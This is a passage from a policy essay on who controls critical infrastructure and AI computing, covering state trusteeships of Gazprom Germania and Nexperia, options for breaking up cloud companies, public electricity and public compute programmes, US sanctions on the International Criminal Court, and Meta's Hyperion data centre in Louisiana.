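**Gazprom Germania**, a German business owned by the Russian state company Gazprom, traded gas and ran some of the country's largest storage sites. In spring 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Gazprom tried to pass it to an obscure buyer and wind it up without the approval German law required. On 4 April the economy minister put the federal network regulator in charge as trustee. The regulator held all the shareholder votes and could replace the managers.

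Russia retaliated in May by banning deliveries to most of the group. The trustee had to buy replacement gas at far higher prices, and the German state lent it about €10 billion. In November, seven months after the temporary trusteeship began, the government wiped out Gazprom's shares and took ownership. Customers kept their gas throughout.

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers buy in enormous numbers. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to restrict what Nexperia could do with its assets. The order could last a year at most, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*. Separately, as the Dutch government stresses in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), some of Nexperia's own directors went to court. In October the court suspended the chief executive, who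 was also Wingtech's founder, and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

Wingtech's holding company kept ownership but lost its majority of votes, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. It kept a single share so that it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive information. This is a careful way to separate control from ownership, and it requires no compensation for the shares themselves.

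But the court could not control the factory in China. About 70% of Nexperia's shipments had come from its plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that China blocked exports from the plant and Honda had to halt some car production. The Dutch government dropped its order in November 2025, but the court's measures stayed in force, and the company's Chinese and European halves came into conflict.

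A year later, Nexperia and Wingtech were still in dispute. Nexperia was seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others, according to *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026). *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that Wingtech was seeking CNY 8 billion, about $1.2 billion, in a Chinese court and had lost 93% of its revenue. On 11 November the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to drop parts of its Chinese lawsuit or face fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (Evertiq, 2026).

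### What this would mean for a cloud company

A government breaking up a cloud company would first have to decide which parts to separate. Separating Amazon's cloud business from its retail business would be simplest, because Amazon already reports their results separately, but it would not help customers who cannot switch to another cloud provider. If the complaint is that a cloud company gives scarce chips to its own AI laboratory, the law should separate renting out chips from making AI models, and ban the company from owning shares in its large AI customers. If the complaint is too little competition, the government would have to split the cloud business itself into two companies, each with a copy of the software.

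A spin-off, in which shareholders receive shares in the new company, solves Judge Brinkema's problem of finding a buyer, but it may not change who is in charge. If Alphabet spun off Google's cloud with the same classes of shares, Larry Page and Sergey Brin would together hold a majority of votes in both companies. The 1935 Act dealt with unfair voting structures as well as ownership, and a modern law would have to cover both, perhaps by requiring one vote per share in the new company.

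Compensation depends on the method. In a spin-off, the owners keep the value in a different form, which is why North American's argument failed. In a forced sale, they receive whatever the buyer pays. If a cloud division is worth $100 billion, but only four companies can afford it and competition law rules out three of them, the fourth has no competing bidder and might offer only $70 billion. The owners would then lose $30 billion. With a temporary administrator, the owners may claim for damage done while they lacked control. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1951 that the government had to cover a coal company's losses from the operation of its mine during a wartime seizure.

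A government that takes a company's shares outright usually has to pay for them. But shareholders in Northern Rock, a failed British bank, got nothing after the government took it over in 2008, because the valuer had to assume that public support had ended. Taking over a profitable cloud company would cost much more.

| Tool | What the company would lose | Who could run the service | Compensation | Which country could do it |
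|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions | Some freedom over design, contracts and takeovers | The company | Normally none | Any country, for sales to its own customers |
| Loss of the licence | The right to sell there | Rivals, after customers have moved | Usually none if it broke the conditions | The same |
| Temporary administrator | The votes in a local subsidiary | The administrator, with the existing staff | Possibly, for losses the administrator causes | The country where the subsidiary is registered |
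| Separation | A whole business, permanently | Its current managers, under a new board | Shares in the new company or the sale price | The United States for the parent; others for local assets |

The largest cloud companies are all American, so only the United States can easily restructure them. The president could not do it alone. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure. The European Union could order a sale under the Digital Markets Act, but normally only after finding that a gatekeeper had broken the rules at least three times in eight years.

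A British administrator who took over Amazon's local subsidiary would be in much the same position as the Dutch court. The administrator would control the buildings near London but not the software that engineers in Seattle write and update. The October 2025 fault in Virginia disrupted British banks and the tax authority's website, which shows that British services depend on Amazon's American operations. The United States could also respond as China did and block software updates for the seized data centres.

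Some companies have begun to reduce this dependence themselves. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026 and says its staff in the EU could keep it running if it lost its connection to the rest of the company. Microsoft promised in 2025 to keep a backup of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use in an emergency. Both arrangements are largely untested, and a government could require companies to test them in front of outside observers as a licence condition.

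Finding a company to take over afterwards is even harder. Bulb's customers went to Octopus, which became Britain's largest electricity supplier. If Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% of the British market, moving Amazon's customers to Microsoft would double their joint contribution to the concentration index, from 1,800 to 3,600. An administrator should therefore first look for a way to make the business independent.

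### Scale, security and delay

Opponents of separation say it would lose the savings that come from size. Large cloud companies do save money by writing software once and using it in every data centre, but these savings may stop growing well below Amazon's size. Splitting Amazon's cloud evenly would create two companies, each with about the market share Google had in 2025, when Google's cloud was already making a healthy profit. Google's cloud also benefits from the rest of Google, though, so this comparison favours separation.

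The 1935 Act dealt with this objection well by letting a group keep a second system if it proved that separation would destroy substantial economies. The AT&T precedent is mixed. The economists Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that American telecommunications patenting rose after the break-up, mostly at companies outside the old Bell System. But Bell Labs, AT&T's research centre, later shrank. A law that split a cloud company would probably need to specify what happens to the company's research.

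The security objection is that a country in a technological race should not weaken its strongest companies. Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, warned in 1981 that breaking up AT&T would harm military communications. The Justice Department went ahead, and the settlement required the local companies to give the government a single point of contact for emergencies. A cloud separation could include a similar term. The objection is much stronger against seizing part of a foreign company, which can disrupt supply, as it did for Nexperia's customers. A country that depends on imported software should secure its supply before it appoints an administrator.

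Delay is the most serious problem. North American lost its final appeal eleven years after Congress passed the 1935 Act, and AT&T's break-up took more than nine years from the day the government sued. The Google search case has lasted more than six years, and by December 2026 the appeal court still had not ruled. AI chips may be out of date within five or six years, which is less time than a court might take to decide who should own them.

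The delay comes partly from having to prove each company's guilt, which a law like the 1935 Act avoids. Congress could define which businesses one company may not combine, set a deadline, and let companies file their own plans, as it did in 1935. During any litigation, a regulator could forbid the company to make it harder for customers to leave or to merge the businesses more closely, so that they could still be separated when the case ended.

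## Public ownership and the risk of government control

An administrator who rescues a failing company eventually sells it or hands it back. A government can also own a service permanently, or run a public one alongside the private companies. Americans have done both with electricity for about a century, and several governments are now trying to run public AI computing services alongside private ones.

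### The case for public ownership

Supporters of public ownership make two main claims. The first is that voters can remove the people in charge of a publicly owned service, which answers Benn's fifth question more directly than competition law can. The second is that a public service limits what private owners can demand, because customers and officials can compare the two.

Franklin Roosevelt made the second claim in a campaign speech in Portland, Oregon, in September 1932. He expected private companies to go on supplying most electricity, but thought any community unhappy with its company should be free to set up its own utility. He compared this right to "a birch rod in the cupboard", which a parent takes out only when scolding has failed. He also wanted federal power projects to be a "yardstick", so that a company charging much more would have to explain why.

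Advocates of public computing reason in a similar way. *Code Dependency* (Shearer and Davies, 2026) argues that the British government's AI plans would change where AI companies are based but not who owns them or what they are for. Shearer and Davies want the state to ask for something in return when companies use public infrastructure, such as ownership stakes or openly published models. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, adds that voters hold states answerable for many decisions that companies make. For example, a health minister who will be blamed when hospital records go offline has good reason to want some control over the computers those records depend on.

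### What public electricity shows

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933, generates power for about 10 million people in seven states and delivers it mostly through local utilities owned by cities and cooperatives. Nationwide, about 2,000 public utilities serve roughly one electricity customer in seven. Nebraska is the only state where public bodies and cooperatives supply everyone's electricity.

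Households with public utilities pay less on average than customers of shareholder-owned ones, usually by more than a tenth. Cheaper financing could explain much of that gap, even without better management. The utility in the earlier example had a $10 billion rate base and a 7.5% return, and its customers owed $3 billion a year. If a city owned the same plants, ran them no better, and borrowed all the money at 4.5%, its financing would cost $450 million a year instead of $750 million, and the average price would fall by 10%, from 12 cents a kilowatt-hour to 10.8.

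Customers do keep that money, but some of it comes from taxpayers elsewhere. Public utilities pay no federal income tax, and their lenders usually pay none on the interest they earn. Many also have first call on cheap power from federal dams. Private companies complained in the 1930s that the TVA was a false yardstick for their prices, because it could assign part of the cost of its dams to flood control and shipping. Location also affects prices. Nebraska's are among the lowest in the country, but so are Idaho's, where shareholder-owned companies serve most customers and rivers supply much of the power.

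The economist John Kwoka tried to separate the effect of ownership from these advantages in *The Comparative Advantage of Public Ownership* (2005). He found that public utilities delivered electricity to homes at lower cost, while private ones generated it at lower cost. This suggests public ownership does best where service to local customers matters most, though a data centre's costs look more like those of a power plant than those of a local distribution network.

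Public utilities also tend to have shorter outages, but this comparison too overstates their advantage, because a compact town has fewer miles of line for trees to fall on than a rural district. Public ownership also doesn't guarantee reliable power. In December 2022, the TVA ordered rolling blackouts during a winter storm for the first time in its history.

Public ownership also does not prevent overbuilding. In the 1970s a group of public utilities in Washington state began building five nuclear plants because forecasters expected electricity demand to keep growing rapidly. The group finished only one, and in 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two of the others, then the largest municipal default in American history. Officials had relied on a bad forecast rather than pursuing returns for shareholders, and a public utility trying to attract data centres could make the same mistake.

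### Can voters really remove them?

Voters have only indirect control over the TVA's nine directors, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The board sets its own electricity prices, and no state commission reviews them. In spring 2025 President Trump dismissed two directors, which left four, one short of the number needed to take major decisions. The dismissals showed that the president can remove directors, but households that use the TVA's electricity can influence such decisions only by voting in national elections.

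Nebraska comes much closer to the ideal, since customers elect the directors of its public power districts. Even so, the Omaha district's directors decided in 2022 to keep burning coal at the North Omaha plant until 2026, three years later than planned. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that an important reason was the electricity needs of Google and Meta, which had built data centres nearby. The plant's neighbours could vote against the directors, but most of the district's voters live further from the plant.

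At Arizona's Salt River Project, a public utility that serves much of the Phoenix area, landowners elect most of the board, with votes weighted by acreage. Tenants cannot vote. Critics of Meta's ten-vote shares have reason to question this arrangement too.

The turbines at xAI's Colossus site stood in the territory of Memphis Light, Gas and Water, a city-owned utility that buys its power from the TVA. The TVA's board approved 150 megawatts for the site in November 2024. Although two public bodies supplied the project, xAI owned the turbines, so public ownership of the grid gave neighbours little help with their complaint about exhaust.

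Buying out a private utility is also hard. In November 2023 about 70% of Maine's voters rejected a plan to replace the state's two main electricity companies with a public one. The companies' owners spent nearly $40 million opposing it. The likely debt may have influenced voters more than any liking for their utilities, but few campaigns for public ownership can match that spending.

### Public compute as it stands

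Governments have moved much more cautiously with AI computing. The table sets out the main programmes.

| Programme | Size | Funding | Who decides access |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource, a pilot since January 2024 | Equivalent to a few thousand H100 chips at the start, plus donated cloud time | Federal science budgets, with contributions from companies; a 2023 task force had asked for $2.6 billion over six years | Reviewers led by the National Science Foundation, who judge applications from researchers and teachers |
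| EU AI factories | 19 chosen sites; the largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips | About €10 billion from 2021 to 2027, including other supercomputers | EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries, for its share of the time; host countries for theirs |
| EU AI gigafactories, planned | Up to five, with about 100,000 advanced chips each | A planned €20 billion fund, with private investors expected to supply most of the rest | Depends on the contracts with each operator |
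| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 chips in Bristol and a smaller machine in Cambridge | £225 million for Bristol; up to £2 billion promised for public compute by 2030 | UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body, through competitions; ministers set priorities |
| California's CalCompute | A plan, due with the legislature by 1 January 2027 | None unless the legislature votes it | A consortium is drafting the rules |

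JUPITER is the largest machine in these programmes. Its chips are similar to the H100, so it has roughly 24,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Google had about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so JUPITER equals about 0.5% of Google's stock. The US government has a bigger machine, El Capitan, but it mainly serves nuclear-weapons research and would still equal only about 1% of Google's stock.

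If the EU builds all five gigafactories and each of their chips is worth 2.5 H100s, they will hold the equivalent of 1.25 million H100s, a quarter of what Google had at the end of 2025. If Google doubles its stock each year, which is slower than the world total grew in 2025, it will have the equivalent of 40 million by the end of 2028, and the five gigafactories together will equal about 3% of that.

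At this size, public compute cannot do what Roosevelt wanted from public electricity. It mostly offers researchers free computing time, so a hospital or start-up that is unhappy with its cloud bill cannot switch to it. The American programme also depends partly on the companies it might compete with. Microsoft offered the pilot $20 million of cloud credits, and Nvidia contributed technology worth $30 million.

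It could still serve as a yardstick for costs. JUPITER has a budget of about €500 million to buy the machine and run it for six years, or roughly €21,000 a chip. If every chip ran around the clock, each hour would cost about 40 cents. The actual cost per hour will be higher because the chips won't always be in use, and a private company also has to pay for capital, sales staff and idle stock. But a public operator could publish its actual cost every year, and legislators could compare it with what cloud companies charge their governments.

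### Sharing compute as a commons

Some writers want the users of computing capacity to govern it themselves. They draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that communities had managed successfully for generations without selling them or handing them to the state. She identified eight principles that the long-lasting systems tended to share. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies these principles to computing, data and AI models.

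If twenty universities shared 2,000 chips and anyone could submit any amount of work, each job would delay the others, and the queue would grow until the machine was nearly useless. Under Ostrom's principles, the universities would first settle who is a member and how many chips there are to share. They would agree on an allocation, say 100 chips each, contribute in proportion, and publish who used what. A laboratory that exceeded its allocation would lose a day of computing time at first and a month if it kept doing so, and a panel of members would settle disputes quickly and cheaply. The government would leave the universities free to run their own affairs, and several such groups could join together for larger machines.

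The eighth requirement, and the easiest to miss, is that most of the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Garrido-Merchán thinks this requirement most sharply distinguishes a commons from a company, whose owners make the rules, and from a regulator, which applies a statute. He counts the American and European programmes among the efforts to pool compute. But a researcher who applies to them, like a grant applicant, has little say over the rules, so the programmes are more like public services than commons.

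Running compute as a commons suits universities better than the whole industry. A fishery renews itself if people leave enough fish, but chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, and members have to pay to replace them. People who live near a data centre may not use it, so they would need separate representation. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, supports treating compute as a commons but warns that a public cooperative moves control over access from investors to whoever writes the allocation rules. If the cooperative mainly provides access to a private company's closed models, its members may have gained very little independence. Lovén's paper is a short opinion piece and Garrido-Merchán's is a classification, so neither shows that a large compute commons would work.

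### Benn's questions for a government

A public owner has to answer Benn's questions too, and they may matter more for a government than for a company, because a government can also tax, regulate and arrest people. Benn knew that being a minister was not enough to get the answers. He later said that while he was responsible for nuclear power, nobody told him that plutonium from Britain's civil power stations was going to the American weapons programme.

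In August 2025 the US government took a stake of nearly 10% in the chip manufacturer Intel for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants it had already awarded to the company but not yet paid. The government got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5% if Intel gave up majority control of its factories.

The public gained shares that may rise in value, but hardly any control. The government now has a financial interest in one chip company while it decides which of that company's rivals may export to China. A member of Congress could ask which official casts the votes, under what instructions, and who checks that the shareholding plays no part in export decisions. The same questions apply when a government takes shares in a cloud company in exchange for public land or power.

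A government that owned the cloud could cut off its critics without having to pressure a company. Chatham House notes that Indian authorities have often shut down internet access to avoid unrest. A public cloud would therefore need a rule that only a court can suspend a customer, and a board that ministers cannot dismiss at will. The second protection would also make it harder for voters to remove the board.

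### The prosecutor's email

A government can also use a private company's power without owning the company. On 6 February 2025 President Trump declared a national emergency over the International Criminal Court, which had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. The US Treasury put the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, on its sanctions list. That listing generally bars Americans, including American companies, from providing services to him.

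Khan then lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider, the Associated Press reported that May (*Life under sanctions*, JusticeInfo). Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said much the same to journalists, but who had disconnected Khan remained disputed (*Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*, heise online).

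Microsoft denied cutting off the court but confirmed that somebody had disconnected the prosecutor. Both statements can be true, since the court's own administrators might have disconnected the prosecutor, perhaps to protect everyone else's accounts, though Microsoft might also have done it. The British government missed the distinction between the court and the prosecutor. Asked in the House of Lords what the case meant for its own use of Microsoft products, it replied that Microsoft had "strongly denied this action" and that further comment would be inappropriate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025). Under the four-part test of Rosenbacke and colleagues, Microsoft's reply is missing a date and the name of the person who took the decision. Microsoft cited customer confidentiality, but the customer is the court, which could publish the correspondence.

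On 9 October 2026 the US government extended its sanctions to the court as a whole. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said this would cut off the court's resources, "crippling its ability to operate", according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). The Treasury issued licences that allow some dealings to continue. The broadest, which covers rent, salaries and other routine services, expires on 7 April 2027. Another allows telecommunications, office software, data storage and cloud services, and has no stated end date, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*.

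These licences do not cover people the Treasury has sanctioned individually, such as the court's president, Tomoko Akane, whom it listed in August. An American cloud company may go on storing the court's files but may not serve its president. In Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026), the lawyer Peter Harrell interprets the cloud licence as an attempt to avoid giving Europeans another reason to leave American suppliers. If he is right, the threat of losing customers restrained the US government somewhat. But the Treasury can withdraw a licence at any time, so the court cannot rely on it.

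### Reading data and stopping a service

Foreign customers worry about losing a service, as in the court's case, and also about the US government reading their data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a company subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data it controls when it receives a valid order, wherever it stores that data. The law settled a dispute that began in 2013, when Microsoft refused to give prosecutors emails from a server in Dublin.

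Critics sometimes overstate how freely US officials can access data on European servers under the CLOUD Act. IO+'s *How a French judge exposes your tech dependency* (2026), for example, refers to access to data regardless of where it is stored, but investigators normally need a judge's warrant to get the content of messages, and a company can challenge the demand in court. However, the order comes from an American judge applying American law, and the customer may never hear of it. In June 2025 a senior lawyer at Microsoft's French subsidiary told a French Senate inquiry, under oath, that he could not guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without French approval.

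An American who dislikes either power can vote, lobby Congress and sue, but someone abroad has much weaker options. In Grant and Keohane's terms, a president answers to the people who elected him, while the ICC's staff in The Hague are only affected by his decision. Congress can end a national emergency, but the president can veto the attempt, so in practice it takes two-thirds of both houses. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing the ICC order against two American human-rights advocates because it probably violated their right to free speech. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that foreign organisations working abroad have no such right under the American constitution, so a Dutch charity would struggle to bring the same case.

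This is why Benn's fifth question, how we can get rid of those in power, is awkward for a European ministry that rents its computing from Amazon. The ministry can replace Amazon with some trouble, but it cannot remove the US government, which can give Amazon orders.

### Owning it at home

European governments could own their computing, or make sure European companies do. Then a German minister who cut off a hospital's computing would have to answer to German courts and voters.

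*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty (ownership and jurisdiction) from operational sovereignty (the practical ability to run and change the system). European public bodies own JUPITER, but it runs on chips designed by Nvidia in California, and the US government could block replacements or software support. The machine would not stop immediately, as a cancelled email account does, but Europe would be left with ageing equipment.

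Locally owned companies can also come under foreign pressure. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge under American sanctions, said she lost credit cards issued in Canada and the Netherlands, according to Cybernews. IO+ quotes her French colleague Nicolas Guillou as calling his life under sanctions a "civil death". He says one American link in a chain of services can block the whole chain. Non-American banks have obeyed American sanctions because they need access to dollars. Belgium has called for the EU to use its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with listed foreign sanctions. That might help the judges, but banks could then be penalised in Europe for obeying the sanctions and in the United States for refusing.

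A national company can also be sold. Shearer and Davies point out that DeepMind was a British success until Google bought it. A government can block such a sale, but it may then feel obliged to keep the company in business with public contracts. Lovén notes that national programmes of this kind have tended to become captive to a few favoured suppliers.

### Limits that bind the firm and the state

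Customers can instead try to make a shutdown order harder to carry out. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to write that promise into its contracts with European governments. The promise is useful because a judge might suspend an order while the case continued. But an American company must obey a final American court ruling, whatever its contracts say.

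Encryption can protect data more reliably than a promise. The customer scrambles its files before uploading them and keeps the key on its own equipment. If a prosecutor then orders the cloud company to hand over the files, it can produce only the scrambled version. The protection works equally well against a curious employee. It is strongest for stored files, because a computer normally has to unscramble data to work on it, and an AI system works on data constantly. Newer chips can protect data even while it is being processed, but the customer has to trust the chip's maker. Encryption also does not prevent a customer from being cut off from its files.

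A treaty can bind the state directly. Since 2017 Estonia has had an agreement to keep copies of its most important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, with protection much like an embassy's. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of the building without its permission. Luxembourg was a friendly country willing to sign, but the United States has little reason to give up its power over its own companies. Estonia's treaty also does not stop anyone withdrawing the software that runs in the data centre.

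### More than one supplier

For many customers, the cheapest protection is the ability to switch suppliers. The International Criminal Court has been replacing Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, an open-source German package. If the supplier withdrew, the court would lose its help and updates but could keep running and repairing its own copy, and nobody could switch the software off from outside.

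A ministry that uses both Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services can cope if either has a technical failure or raises its prices, but one order from the US government could stop both. According to Cybernews, Amazon, Google and Microsoft together hold about 70% of Europe's cloud market. To guard against a government cutting off its services, a ministry needs at least one supplier that answers to a different government.

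A standby cloud supplier costs money even if it is never used. Suppose an agency pays €10 million a year for its cloud, and a working standby costs another €3 million. If a sudden cut-off would cost the agency €40 million, the standby is worth paying for only if the chance of a cut-off is above 7.5% a year, and the real chance seems far lower for most agencies. For a hospital group that would lose €300 million, the threshold for the same standby is 1%. Governments should therefore pay first for standbys where a stoppage would endanger people, and accept the risk for minor systems such as canteen bookings.

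Public buyers can also help alternatives survive. In July 2026 the campaign group ARTICLE 19 and others wrote to Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to make British and open alternatives a standard part of public contracts. That would give smaller suppliers steady customers. But if officials favour British firms too heavily, those firms may become as complacent as the ones they replace, so each contract should let future buyers switch suppliers and take their data with them.

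For the largest AI systems, having several suppliers is much harder. Training one requires thousands of linked chips in one place, and a backup on that scale would double the cost. Most alternative suppliers buy their chips from Nvidia, whose exports the US government controls. A customer can also spread its computing among several countries more easily than its officials can escape a sanctions list. Khan's replacement email account did not help sanctioned judges who could not pay for a hotel.

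## All five questions put to one project: Meta's data centre in Louisiana

Meta is building a data centre called Hyperion in Richland Parish, a rural county in northeast Louisiana, at an expected cost of $50 billion. Entergy Louisiana, a utility with 1.1 million customers, is building three gas-fired power plants to serve it and has applied to build seven more. The Louisiana Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, plans to vote on that application on 16 December 2026. Much of the evidence is public, but Meta's contract with Entergy is confidential.

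### What power has Meta got?

Each plant can produce 754 megawatts, so ten could produce 7.54 gigawatts. Paul Arbaje writes in The Lens, a New Orleans news site, that this is more than New York City uses on average. Arbaje works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the plants and is a party to the case.

Meta's own figure is lower. Rachel Peterson, its vice-president for data centres, said in an Entergy announcement that the site could grow to 5 gigawatts. The plants' capacity is one and a half times that. A utility needs some spare capacity for breakdowns, and Peterson may have counted only the computers, not their cooling, but the public can't see how Meta calculated its demand.

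Reports of the price also differ. Arbaje puts the new application at more than $15 billion, including $13.6 billion for the plants and some batteries. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (2026), from the New Orleans public radio station WWNO, gives $21.37 billion. The larger total may include more of the 240 miles of new power lines.

Meta will not own the plants, but its plans largely determine what Entergy builds. The expected cost of Waterford 5, one of the first three plants, rose sharply, and Entergy notified Meta on 7 January 2026. On 19 February, Meta told Entergy to carry on, WWNO reports.

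The project also uses Entergy's legal power to take land. Dustin McAnn, a cattle farmer, learned that Entergy wanted to run a power line across his pasture when he found a survey stake in front of his barn, according to WWNO's *Entergy wants their land for Meta's power lines* (2026). For another line, Entergy needs rights over 320 pieces of land and had acquired 41 by November. It has asked a court to force the owners of 14 more to grant those rights. If the commission finds that a line serves a public need, Entergy can cite that finding in court.

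### Where did it get it from?

Meta earned its money in the market, mostly from advertising, but it needed a lot from Louisiana. The state had bought much of the original site years earlier, hoping to attract a car factory. A 2024 state law exempts large data centres from sales tax on their equipment for 20 years.

In *Commission rules Meta can withhold critical data center information*, the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group that is also fighting the plants, puts Meta's tax breaks at $3.3 billion. When the state announced the project in December 2024, it expected at least 500 permanent jobs. That works out at $6.6 million of waived tax per job, though the expansion may create more jobs. As in Virginia, the true cost to the state also depends on whether Meta would have come without the tax breaks.

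Few people could question these terms while the state was negotiating them. Meta used a subsidiary called Laidley LLC, and Governor Jeff Landry and dozens of state officials signed non-disclosure agreements.

Meta also benefited from a change in the commission's rules. Louisiana utilities normally have to test the market before building a plant, to show that nobody else can supply the power more cheaply. On 17 December 2025 the commission voted 4 to 1 for the "Lightning Directive", which waives this rule if the utility can show:

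- that a customer who is new to the state, or growing there, has signed a contract for 15 years or more
- that the state's development agency has confirmed the customer's interest in writing
- that it expects to run short of capacity
- that the customer will pay at least half of the plant's fixed costs.

The commission then aims to vote within eight months of an application. Jean-Paul Coussan, the commissioner who proposed the directive, said outsiders could still join a case and participate fully. Another commissioner, Eric Skrmetta, called the directive the policy the commission had already used for Meta, with "racing stripes". He has a point, because the first three plants also got an exemption from bidding. But the commission granted that exemption on the facts of a single case, after a three-day hearing, whereas the directive covers every future plant that qualifies.

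The way the commission adopted it is harder to defend. The agenda listed the item as "Directive on Commission's Lightning Initiative" and did not mention the bidding rule. Davante Lewis, who cast the only vote against, said commissioners received the text minutes before voting. He supported the aim but wanted a more open process. An industrial customers' group had suggested changes days earlier, so at least one outside organisation seems to have seen a draft.

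Hawkins (2026), in *Tracked changes*, reports that Larry Hand, an Entergy vice-president, wrote or suggested changes to commissioners' motions on two occasions. Companies often offer regulators draft wording, but the other parties should be able to see who wrote it.

### In whose interests does it exercise it?

Commissioner Foster Campbell made the fullest official case for the project when he moved to approve the first three plants in August 2025. He described it as a chance to bring jobs to one of the poorest regions of Louisiana, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session* (2025). He also pointed out that the commission's staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association supported the settlement. The commission approved the motion 4 to 1, with Lewis against.

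Entergy says Meta will pay its full cost of service, and that its payments will save other customers about $2.65 billion by helping to cover fixed costs such as storm repairs. Spread over 20 years, that is about $120 a year for each customer. Meta has also promised money for poorer customers' bills and for energy efficiency.

Those customers are at risk mainly after Meta's contracts end. The contract for the first three plants lasts 15 years, which the Alliance told BIZ Magazine is less than half the plants' expected life, and the contract for the next seven lasts 20 years. The parties to Entergy Louisiana's settlement, *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025), agreed to treat the first three plants as resources for all customers, so everyone else could keep paying for them if Meta left.

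The table estimates how much, on these assumptions:

1. The latest cost estimates are right.
2. Customers repay the first three plants evenly over 30 years. For the next seven, Entergy's own estimate is that 75% will be paid off when the contract ends.
3. Meta pays its full share until each contract ends, and then leaves.
4. Other customers repay the rest over 15 years for the first three plants and 10 years for the next seven. Entergy earns 7.5% on the unpaid balance, the rate in the earlier example and not its actual one.
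5. Nobody else buys the power.

| | First three plants | Next seven plants and batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $4.0 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Unpaid when the contract ends | $2.0 billion | $3.4 billion |
| The same, per Entergy customer | $1,800 | $3,100 |
| Unpaid amount plus Entergy's return | $3.2 billion | $4.8 billion |

A household would pay less than the average shown, because the average includes factories, which use far more electricity. The estimates also leave out at least $470 million of lines and equipment for the first project. Entergy proposed to charge that cost to customers generally, though some of the lines and equipment may make their own supply more reliable.

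The fifth assumption is deliberately harsh, and Entergy disputes it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Entergy Doesn't Want Louisianans to Know*, the company argues that Louisiana will need the first three plants in the 2040s even if Meta closes its site. The settlement supports this, because Entergy's plans at the time already included four new plants between 2041 and 2044. If Meta left then, the first three plants could replace most of those four. The argument is weaker for ten plants, unless Entergy's forecast of demand from its other customers has grown a great deal since.

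Assuming Entergy's figure of $2.65 billion in savings is correct, and leaving out Entergy's return, other customers would break even if the plants were still worth about half of the $5.4 billion left to pay. That is quite possible, but nobody can be sure what a gas plant will be worth in the 2040s, and outsiders can't check the savings without seeing the contract.

Higher construction costs would increase other customers' exposure. Waterford 5 is now expected to cost $1.755 billion, 63% more than Entergy first said. Other parts of the project became cheaper, so the total rose by only about 10%, to $4.36 billion. Entergy's latest quarterly report shows no increase because it compares the current forecast with a later estimate, not the original. Logan Burke, who runs the Alliance, says Meta will pay more during its contract, but on the table's assumptions, a 15-year contract leaves half of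 any overrun to other customers. For the next seven plants, a 10% overrun would add $340 million to the unpaid balance. The commission declined to cap the cost of the first three plants.

Meta could also leave before a contract ends. If it left the first contract after ten years, other customers would face about $2.7 billion, less whatever termination fee it paid. According to S&P Global, the commission's consultants said the fee would not cover the full cost because they and Entergy had failed to get Meta to agree to that. Critics objected that the contract is with Laidley, not Meta. The settlement partly deals with this by requiring Entergy to obtain guarantees from the parent company, but its public terms give no amounts. The commission's staff said they were not approving the contract, although it is the main protection for other customers.

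### To whom is it accountable?

Entergy answers to the commission in the full sense that Bovens described. In the 2025 case, the parties sent the company more than 1,400 requests for information, and seven witnesses testified in person. Meta was not a party, so nobody could question it in the same way. Consumer and environmental groups tried to have Meta added to the case, but the judge ruled that wanting information was not a good enough reason. Their subpoena also failed, because it came too close to the hearing.

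The Alliance and the Union of Concerned Scientists tried again in June 2026, well before the hearing on the next seven plants. They argued that Entergy's application relied on Meta's numbers without showing how Meta had calculated them, according to WWNO's *Judge sends Meta subpoena fight to full Public Service Commission* (2026). Entergy and the commission's staff opposed the request. On 10 July an administrative law judge, who hears evidence for the commission, partly granted it and ordered Meta to hand over documents supporting its figures for investment, permanent jobs and electricity demand.

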